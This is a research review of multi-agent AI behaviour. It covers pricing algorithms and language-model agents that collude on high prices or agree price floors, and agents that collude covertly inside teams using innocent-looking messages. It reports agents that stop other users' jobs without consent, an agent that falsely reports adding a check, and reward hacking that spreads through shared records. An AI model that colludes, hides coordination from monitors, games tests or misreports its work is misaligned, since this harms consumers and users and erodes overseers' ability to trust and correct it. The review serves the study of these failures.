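In one representative setting, a pair of algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to settle on high prices, and by then almost all experimentation had stopped. Critics argue that the high prices are an artefact of this process, because the algorithms stop exploring before they find profitable price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) identifies conditions under which Q-learners lock in high prices this way. It follows earlier work in calling collusion "genuine" when rewards and punishments sustain it and "spurious" when the algorithms have only missed a profitable cut.

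Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the two explanations most thoroughly in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 new pairs in the same market and reproduced the original findings. Prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. They then switched learning off and tried other interventions.

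When one algorithm was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after being undercut. Untrained pairs, whose tables held random numbers, also returned to their old prices in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs, which returned faster. A return to the old price is therefore weak evidence of a punishment strategy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched algorithms with strangers from other training runs, an index based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13. When they paired each algorithm with a programmed grim-trigger player that began by cooperating, 77 per cent of the algorithms undercut it within four periods and set off its permanent punishment.

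Their most damaging result is that cheating would be profitable. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy is a poor way to cheat, so they calculated the most profitable long-run plan against each partner's fixed table. These plans raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. The partner's reaction deters a one-period cut, but better plans remain profitable and the algorithms never try them.

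Calvano and colleagues reported that about half their pairs were in equilibrium along the path they actually followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this is compatible with their own result, because they read the earlier check as covering one change at a time. Their main runs also used a fixed training length, whereas the original study used a test of stability. When they retrained five pairs by the original rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent. That gain is smaller than in the main runs, which suggests that longer training removes part of the problem, though five pairs is a small sample.

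Still, unfinished learning alone can't easily explain why short-sighted and forgetful algorithms price so much lower. A rule that punishes every departure from the usual price, whether up or down, looks odd but can be part of an equilibrium. The criticism also may not apply to better learners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer method that can choose any price instead of one from a short list. The successful runs showed cooperation backed by rewards and punishments that discouraged price cuts.

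The high prices have replicated well, but the claim that Q-learners defend them with effective threats has not. The practical importance of Q-learning is also doubtful. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the same amount of training, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200, and real firms have many prices to choose from. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude, and notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use this algorithm. Some form of learning is not rare, however. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning.

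### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Because stations that adopt may differ from the rest in ways that affect their profits, they used adoption decisions at the level of a station's headquarters to separate the software's effect from those differences.

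After petrol stations adopted algorithmic pricing, margins rose only at those with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted it. The 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues put the increase at 28 per cent where both stations in a two-station market adopted, and found no change where only one did.

Better demand prediction alone would not easily explain this pattern, since stations without competitors should have gained from it too. The pattern is consistent with the programs softening competition when competing stations both use them. But the study does not show what the programs were doing. They may have learned to punish price cuts, followed rules that someone wrote, or reacted so quickly that undercutting stopped being worthwhile. The data also come from the first years of adoption, well before firms could use a language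 model to set prices.

Later evidence covers more firms but is less informative about the cause. Adams and co-workers reported in 2026 that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, and that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010. Markups can grow because a firm competes less or because it prices better, and we can't tell which from an increase across many firms.

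### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no training period in the market, which removes the main practical objection to the Q-learning results. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market designed by Calvano and colleagues. Each agent received its cost, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer. It was instructed to maximise the user's long-run profit.

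The team compared two versions of these instructions. One told the agent to avoid actions that "undermine profitability", and the other reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. The team ran each version 21 times for 300 periods. Both produced prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to monopoly levels. The second version's average profit gives an index of about 0.55. A shopkeeper could easily write either instruction without thinking about competition law.

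To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of these were about avoiding one. The team then went back to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with one of these sentences and had it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences recommending undercutting lowered them by 0.038. These effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between competitive and monopoly prices, but they show that plans to avoid a price war are one cause of the high prices.

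The evidence that agents actually punished price cuts is weaker. After a rival lowered its price by 0.10, agents with the first version of the instructions lowered theirs by only about 0.01 in the next period. They also sometimes charged more than a monopolist would, which was plainly a mistake. When an agent with the first version competed against one with the second, the agent with the second version charged less and earned more. Telling agents that earlier profits are better than later ones should in theory weaken a cartel, but it left the average price almost unchanged, at 1.685 against 1.689.

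The main runs with GPT-4 date from December 2023 and January 2024. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, again in 21 runs. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the index was

(27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43.

The newer model colluded less successfully than GPT-4 did with the same instructions, though it still priced well above the competitive level. The same runs score about 0.7 if the index uses prices instead of profits, because prices that are too high or badly matched raise the average price without raising profits. Studies that use different versions of the index are therefore hard to compare. In 2025 the team also reported varying degrees of the tendency in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

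Other groups have found similar behaviour in different markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce and ended up dividing the market between them. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that sellers drifted towards high prices even with no channel for coordinating, and that warnings in their instructions often did not prevent this.

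Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit, sold goods that cost them all 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Fish and colleagues mention a similar result from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which models used the available means of communication to collude.

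Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Price matching alone is not enough to show that, because firms with identical costs and very similar products would also match prices under fierce competition, at close to 10. The key evidence would be how far above 10 the matched prices were, but Anthropic does not report this, a collusion index, or the number of runs. The agreed price floors are much stronger evidence of collusion, since competing sellers have no use for them.

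### High prices without an agreement

Competition law in most places targets agreements. Agents that negotiate a price floor have made an agreement, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. When agents reach high prices by watching each other, without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Researchers disagree about how much of this behavior counts as collusion.

Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments gives firms a reason to maintain them. They argue that firms would soon drop an algorithm that charged high prices only because it had failed to optimise, so regulators could ignore it. Fish and colleagues define collusion more broadly to include any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* quotes the main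 argument for the broader definition, that customers lose from high prices whatever strategy or learning process produces them. It uses similarly broad terminology, but warns regulators against treating every high price set by an algorithm as the joint work of several firms.

Calvano and colleagues' argument about bad algorithms is less reassuring than it sounds, because a firm can tell that it is earning more than before but can't easily tell that a cleverer plan would earn 17.5 per cent more still. High prices can also arise without bad algorithms or threats. A later version of *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a result by Arunachaleswaran and co-workers in which one firm uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which does nearly as well in the long run as the best single price would have done, and the other firm maximises its own revenue. Prices end up close to the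 monopoly level, although neither firm's program contains a punishment.

The broader definition therefore seems better for measuring harm, but the cause of the high prices still matters to anyone who wants to lower them. If threats keep prices up, an authority can look for the threats in the software. If the prices depend on two particular algorithms having learned together, it might do more good to disturb the pairing, for instance by requiring one firm to change its software. The effect may be temporary, since when Calvano and colleagues rematched their algorithms and let them keep learning, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2 and then partly recovered.

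Neither definition determines who is responsible. The merchant in Fish and colleagues' experiment asks for good long-run profits and never suggests colluding. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and said a company needs someone who understands how its pricing technology works.

### Collusion inside a team

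Collusion can also occur among agents that are supposed to share a goal, when some of them pursue their own aim at the team's expense. The designers have written down what the team should achieve, so researchers don't need to estimate a competitive price. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this stated goal to turn a measure of cooperation into a measure of safety.

The agents schedule meetings, divide software tasks or transfer patients and supplies between hospitals. They talk for several rounds, then each makes its choices once. Every combination of choices gives each agent a known reward, and the team's objective is the sum of these rewards. The first measure, overall regret, is the gap between the best possible total and the total the team reached. If the best total is 40, the worst is 10 and the team gets 34, its regret is 6, or 0.2 after dividing by the range of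 30.

A team can fall short through incompetence, so Nakamura and colleagues use a second measure to see which agents lost most from the shortfall. For each agent, they calculate how much more it could have earned by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs. If two suspected colluders could each have earned 1 more point and two other agents could each have earned 3 more, the colluders' "coalition advantage" is 3 − 1 = 2.

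The hospital experiments show why the second measure is necessary. The researchers told some agents to favour their coalition without lowering the team's total. When the coalition included the agent in charge of shared supplies, overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as for honest teams, but the coalition usually came out ahead of everyone else. Checking only the total would have missed this. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer options and often failed to gain an advantage.

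Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5. The scores often did not match the agents' actions. Some agents planned to collude but then made choices that gave them no advantage, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". The plan may have been impossible, or the colluders may have coordinated badly. In the software-task setting, for example, some tactics for persuading teammates backfired because the colluders all went for the same attractive task. In other cases, the agents' actions favoured the coalition although their messages looked innocent. Agents can also communicate covertly on channels that people monitor, so innocent-looking messages do not rule out collusion.

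This distinction affects how we should read the pricing experiments. Anthropic's report that agents agreed on price floors is evidence of a plan to collude, and the prices the agents then charged would show whether they kept to it. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, mostly have evidence of high prices, with only a few written remarks about price wars to explain them.

In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without suggesting any improper use. They tested 19 models and compared each with a version that had only a public channel.

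| | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's own reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message score rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The paper concludes that most models have a propensity to collude when they get a secret channel. The left column only weakly supports this. Any rise above zero counts, so about half the models would show one by chance even if the channel had no effect, and 11 of 19 is close to half. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and the experiment can't fully separate that from the effect of secrecy. In one message that the paper gives as an example of unprompted behaviour, an agent proposes that the pair "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", which is what a good teammate would say. The right column is much more convincing, but it only shows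 that models will collude when told to favour their own pair.

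## Tests of agent teams on shared work

A team can also fall short when none of its members is working against it. Two agents may duplicate work, wait for each other, or write code that doesn't fit together. Cooperation researchers count such miscoordination as lost performance, the gap between what a team achieved and what it could have achieved, while failure-prevention researchers treat it as a source of harm. Which description fits better often depends on the task. A company loses time and money when two coding agents overwrite each other's work, but an urgent patient goes unseen when each of a clinic's booking agents assumes that another has dealt with the case.

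Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to fade as agents became more capable. Tests on realistic work give some idea of how far it has, and of when it is worth using several agents for a job that one could do.

### What goes wrong in team transcripts

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular frameworks, which are programs that arrange language models into teams with roles such as programmer and tester. Their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, came out of the following process:

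1. Expert annotators read transcripts without a fixed list of faults and described whatever went wrong.
2. They grouped these descriptions into 14 failure modes.
3. Several annotators labelled the same transcripts independently, discussed their disagreements and sharpened the definitions.
4. A language model then used the definitions to label many more transcripts.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For example, two raters who agree on 94 per cent of labels, when chance would give 50 per cent, have a kappa of (0.94 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.88. The human annotators' kappa was 0.88, and the model's kappa with them was 0.77.

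| Category | Share of failures | Most common modes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

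Summaries based on an earlier version of the study give 42, 37 and 21 per cent for the three categories.

Many of these failures have little to do with interaction, since a single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early. MAST shows what goes wrong in teams, but it doesn't compare them with a single agent doing the same work, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from having a team. Design does matter, since changing one framework's instructions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points and changing its structure raised it by 15.6.

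The teams in MAST also shared a workspace and a central program that ran them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that serve different principals and keep their information private. It argues that three MAST modes (repeating steps, losing the conversation's history and restarting the conversation) do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Those three make up about a fifth of all failures in MAST. Other problems appear only in this setting, such as an agent never discovering that another could have done what it needed.

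### One agent compared with several

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests pairs of coding agents and single agents on the same 652 tasks. Each task consists of a real open-source program and two features to add to it. The features usually affect the same code, but the researchers wrote joint solutions to make sure the two are compatible. In the team condition, each agent sees only its own feature, works on its own copy of the program and can message its partner at any time. A script then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent adds both.

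Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of the same models working alone. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. We should expect some decline if each extra agent brings an extra feature. If each feature independently works 83 per cent of the time, all the features will work 69 per cent of the time with two, 57 per cent with three and 47 per cent with four. The measured rates for three and four agents are well below these, so larger teams seem to have difficulties beyond the extra work.

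The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which made conflicting edits less common but did not significantly raise the success rate. Khatua and colleagues explain this result by distinguishing where to edit from what to build. In one failed run, the agents agreed which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use. Early planning did help avoid conflicts, which occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs that opened with a plan and 51.5 per cent of the rest.

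The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. They attributed 42 per cent to wrong expectations about the partner's work, 32 per cent to commitments that an agent broke or that its partner could not verify, and 26 per cent to poor communication. These causes correspond to understanding, commitment and communication, three of the four capabilities in the 2020 agenda for cooperative AI. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on this report, but the merged code did not contain the check.

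The partner could not see the other agent's work because the benchmark keeps the two copies of the program separate until the end. Human developers can usually read each other's unfinished work, so some of the gap between pairs and single agents probably comes from this isolation. Khatua and colleagues contrast their result with human teams, which usually gain from extra members, but the benchmark does not include human pairs.

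In every CooperBench task, two agents have to change overlapping code. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, varied the task and the organisation of the team. They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, and gave each team the same total budget as a single agent. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, one agent assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has a central agent and some direct contact between members. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, on five of the six benchmarks.

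| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 |

In finance, the centralised team scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent, while in Minecraft the independent team scored 70.0 per cent lower. The transcripts help to explain the difference. A financial question splits naturally into news, company filings and business operations, which agents can research at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another,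 although neither task needed a separate agent, and only the third agent did any necessary work. The agents' messages also used the same budget as their reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model, which predicts that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. The office tasks don't quite fit this rule, since the best team slightly beat the single agent's score of 62.9. With six benchmarks, it is also hard to tell whether extra agents don't help because a single agent already scores well or because the task doesn't divide well. The model picked the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations that the researchers had held back, but these came from the same six benchmarks.

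The study's error amplification figures, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for centralised teams, are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. Independent teams failed only 1.18 times as often as single agents, on an average of 63.0 per cent of tasks against 53.4 per cent. In the statistical model, error amplification did not significantly predict success once the other measures were included. The figures are therefore weak evidence that a checking agent makes a team much more reliable.

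It is fair to compare teams and single agents on equal budgets, but people who use teams often spend more. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports that teams of GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents on a test of building software. The difference in score between teams and single agents was statistically significant only for GPT-6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, and the extra money could instead have been spent on letting one agent reason for longer. Lin's *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4.1, and found that at most one of six team designs beat a single agent when both had the same tools and scoring.

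### Searching for bugs and building a game

Most teams in these comparisons had two to four members. Anthropic tested much larger teams in the August 2026 study that also included its pricing experiment. In one test, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the code.

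With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The coordinating agents used 27 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), or about 100,000 per flaw. The independent agents used 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. However, about half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were outside the core code to which the independent agents had been assigned. Within that core code, both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

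The group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easy to find. A comparison with independent agents given the same freedom would have tested this. Coordination did change how the agents worked. They built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, and the independent agents found 9 that the much larger coordinated search missed.

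In a second experiment, the agents depended on one another, unlike in a bug search, where an agent that misses a bug doesn't hinder the others. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Anthropic recorded the fraction of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that each group eventually merged. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents had written. An agent that wrote 80 lines of a 100-line file would score 0.2 for that file.

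As the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of pull requests that were merged fell steeply for the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both closed few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but did so by rarely touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model, both shared code and merged most of its work.

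This only partly fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation of progress. Every group produced a bad game, with a baffling interface and a pace unsuited to human players. Neither instructions that set out teams for programming, art and testing nor putting one agent in charge as chief executive made much difference. The agents had learned to combine their code, but the set-up gave them no feedback on the quality of the game.

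### Agents that serve different people

In all the experiments so far, the agents had a single principal or a common task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user and draw on the same limited resource. This already happens outside the laboratory, for instance when several people's agents add dishes to one food order. The researchers wrote 77 scenarios in four simulated environments and plan to release 74 of them as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

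| Environment | What the users share | Measure of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API key | An overnight budget of tokens for 4 to 16 researchers' computing jobs | Value of the finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan |
| Merge queue | One or two testing machines that four developers need before a software release | Value of the changes merged in time, compared with the best possible plan |
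| Clinic | A fully booked calendar that 17 to 52 callers' agents can edit | Whether an urgent patient gets a slot by the deadline and the patient who gave it up gets another |
| Personal assistant | A food order, restaurant booking or trip for 4, 8 or 16 people | Whether the final order or booking honours one user's particular request |

In each scenario, the researchers compared a team with a coordinator. In a team, every user had an agent, and the agents could exchange messages. A coordinator was a single agent that served everyone. The researchers also tested silent teams, whose agents could not exchange messages. By default, they ran each scenario 20 times in each arrangement, with up to five models.

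The coordinator did better in all four environments. These are the average scores for the two Claude models, in per cent:

| Environment | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API key | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Merge queue | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the personal assistant environment, coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. Most of the failures look like ordinary miscoordination, although they count as conflict under the definitions used for the other experiments because the users' goals differ. Those goals clash only mildly, unlike the incompatible orders that Anthropic gave agents in another experiment.

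In the API key environment, a team that doesn't prioritise jobs can earn nothing. Suppose three users each have a job that needs 50 million tokens and is worth 12, but only once it finishes, and the budget is 100 million tokens. One agent serving all three users can finish two jobs and earn 24. If three agents start at once and share the budget equally, each runs out at 33 million tokens and the group earns nothing. Paliskara and colleagues found that spending on unfinished work was strongly associated with the low scores of larger teams. The share of agents that ever acted also fell as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol.

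Agents running GPT and Qwen models had the opposite fault. They stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A researcher who looked only at the group's total score would therefore reward this behaviour, even though a user whose job was stopped would probably call it a failure.

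Adding a lead, an extra agent that directs the others and has no jobs of its own, improved the Claude teams at every size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, the teams beat the coordinator in scenarios with four and eight users, but not with sixteen.

Teams also had trouble with priorities in the merge queue. In pairs of changes that a team merged, the more valuable one came first only 19 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the coordinator. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents the release manager's order of priority and had a lead drop the last change in the queue, both Claude models reached 97 per cent of the best possible value. Without a lead, Opus 5 agents did about as well if they knew the order, and Sonnet 5 agents did if the researchers also told them to drop the last change.

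At the clinic, when one call contained all the facts about a patient, GPT-5.6-sol's team scored 92.8 per cent and its coordinator 96.8. When the facts were scattered over two to five calls, the team's score fell to 56.9, while the coordinator still scored 92.6. Missing information did not fully explain the failures, because some agent had all the facts by the end for 80 per cent of the patients whom Opus 5's team failed in the scattered scenarios. Opus 5's agents often booked urgent patients for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents tended to offer a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department instead.

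Messages did not help much in the clinic. Silent teams did at least as well as talking ones for every model except GPT-5.6-terra, and Opus 5's silent team did clearly better, at 81.0 per cent against 69.5 on comparable runs. The agents could all read and write the same patient notes, which probably replaced many of the messages. In the API key environment, which had no shared notes, Opus 5's silent teams reached only 7 per cent of the best possible value.

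Three instructions fixed most of the clinic's problems: give urgent patients a visit the same day, act on facts that come from another caller, and book before the call ends. Joint success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, higher than the rates for their coordinators. But the coordinators had not received these instructions, and the first instruction forbids the behaviour that the scoring penalises. The result shows that clear procedures can correct a team's failures, but it is weaker evidence that a team would beat a coordinator given the same procedures.

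The personal assistants failed mostly because users' requests often reached the acting agent too late. One user might want only a side dish, or need to eat early because of medication. In 94 to 99 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent this request to the agent that placed the order or booking. The message reached that agent's context, the text it was working from, before it acted in only 47 to 67 per cent of these runs. Agents honoured 56 to 68 per cent of the requests that arrived in time and 19 to 36 per cent of the others. They also overrode the request at least once in 65 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the model, by removing something the user had asked for or adding something they had declined.

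Paliskara and colleagues tested repairs by rerunning failed runs of Claude teams. Some runs succeed the second time by luck, so the first row below is the baseline.

| Change before the rerun | Opus 5, request honoured | Sonnet 5, request honoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
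| As above, plus notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Having a lead agent helped a lot with the token budget but made almost no difference to group orders. House rules against overriding others and ordering early helped a little, but the overrides continued. The effective fix was a rule built into the software, which no agent could ignore.

The coordinator also has the advantage of reading every user's request in one place, which rival companies or patients with private conditions might reasonably refuse to allow. Some of the behavioural results are less certain than the scores, which come from logs of what the agents did. Claude models judged whether an agent had consent, and the researchers did not check those judgments against people's. Further tests are hard to run because running all 74 scenarios once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

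### A thousand agents and one proof

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team over ten times larger that succeeded. At Anthropic, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 took 28.7 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The theorem is that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995.

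Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. It also gave them the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (smaller results) from an earlier formal proof. One agent led the other 999. Each worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computer without internet access, and submitted proofs to a shared repository, where a grader checked them. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The team succeeded under tight safety controls, with a separate program checking every command before it ran.

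The run had no single-agent control. A thousand agents running for 28.7 hours is more than three years of one agent's time, so the team must have saved a lot of time if most of its members were doing useful work. It is less clear whether a team uses tokens more efficiently. The run used a third as many output tokens as the earlier formal proof, which took dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days, but the newer team had a better model and could build on lemmas from that proof.

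Setting the run beside the other experiments suggests which features of the task made the difference.

| Experiment | Parts that agents can do separately | Automatic check during the work | Shared record | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fermat proof | Yes, after splitting the proof into statements | Yes, in Lean | Database and repository | Complete proof |
| Bug search | Yes | No, other agents reviewed the findings | Forum | Many flaws, at a similar cost to independent search in the same code |
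| Game | Only partly | None for the quality of the game | Forum and repository | Bad games |
| CooperBench | No, the features overlap by design | None for the merged code | None, only messages | About half the solo success rate for leading models |
| Clinic | Partly, since patients compete for slots | None for urgent bookings | Notes and calendar | Worse than a coordinator |

Separable parts let agents work at the same time without needing to know how the others do their work. Once agents have fixed the exact statement of a lemma, one can use it while another is still proving it. The CooperBench agents that agreed on line numbers but not on values lacked such a precise boundary between their parts. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since teams gained most where the questions were independent and lost most where each step depended on the previous one.

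Lean also means that agents don't have to trust each other's reports. If an agent falsely reports that it has finished a proof, the error is soon caught because the computer rejects the proof. In CooperBench, a false report could go unnoticed until the final merge. The rule that made personal assistants read their messages is a much simpler automatic check, and it worked where instructions had not.

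But those two features are not enough. Anthropic's first attempts at the formal proof also had separable statements and Lean, and they failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The researchers solved this by moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and showed which pieces were ready to work on. Since the task stayed the same, this is the best evidence that a shared record matters. The database played a similar role in the later run, although the agents had to decide for themselves how to organise it.

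Comparisons across experiments are weaker evidence because the experiments also differ in their models, budgets and sizes. A better test would be to repeat the Fermat task, removing one feature at a time. The value of a lead agent is especially uncertain. Leads helped with the token budget but not with group orders or the game, and the 1,000-agent run had no leaderless version for comparison.

All 1,000 agents also had the same goal and the same principal, who could give them a lead, a database and a grader. Lean can verify a proof, but the agents sharing a token budget needed somebody to decide whose jobs mattered most. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a lead will not always be available when different people's agents share a workspace, and they propose training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users.

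## Experiments on cheating, conformity and conflict in groups

Team tests measure how much work agents get done together. In other experiments, researchers deliberately put a group under pressure, such as from a cheating teammate, a lying source or conflicting orders, to test whether agents behave worse than they would alone. They keep the model, task and instructions as similar as possible, so that any difference in behavior is likely to come from the group.

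*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, explains why researchers should compare how often a failure occurs with and without interaction between agents. If the failure is just as common without the interaction, the interaction didn't cause it. If it becomes rarer, the interaction was amplifying it, and if it disappears, the interaction was producing it. Some failures, such as collusion, can only happen between agents, so they have no single-agent version for comparison.

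### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) applied this design to reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6-luna. Vaid preregistered the hypotheses, sample size and analysis for each experiment.

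The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong. For example, a test might expect 5 from a function that should return 4, so correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Writing code to pass the faulty test was cheating and against the instructions. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time.

Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 whose members could read one another's earlier submissions in a shared record. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. A further experiment traced this rise to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members that didn't receive it cheated in 4 of 68.

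Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the record, 94 per cent then cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of agents whose record held only honest work. That comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats came from live teammates and so would have appeared most often on problems where cheating was already tempting. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw. The table gives the percentage that cheated.

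| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The effect is still very large. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites work by Hu and co-workers in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

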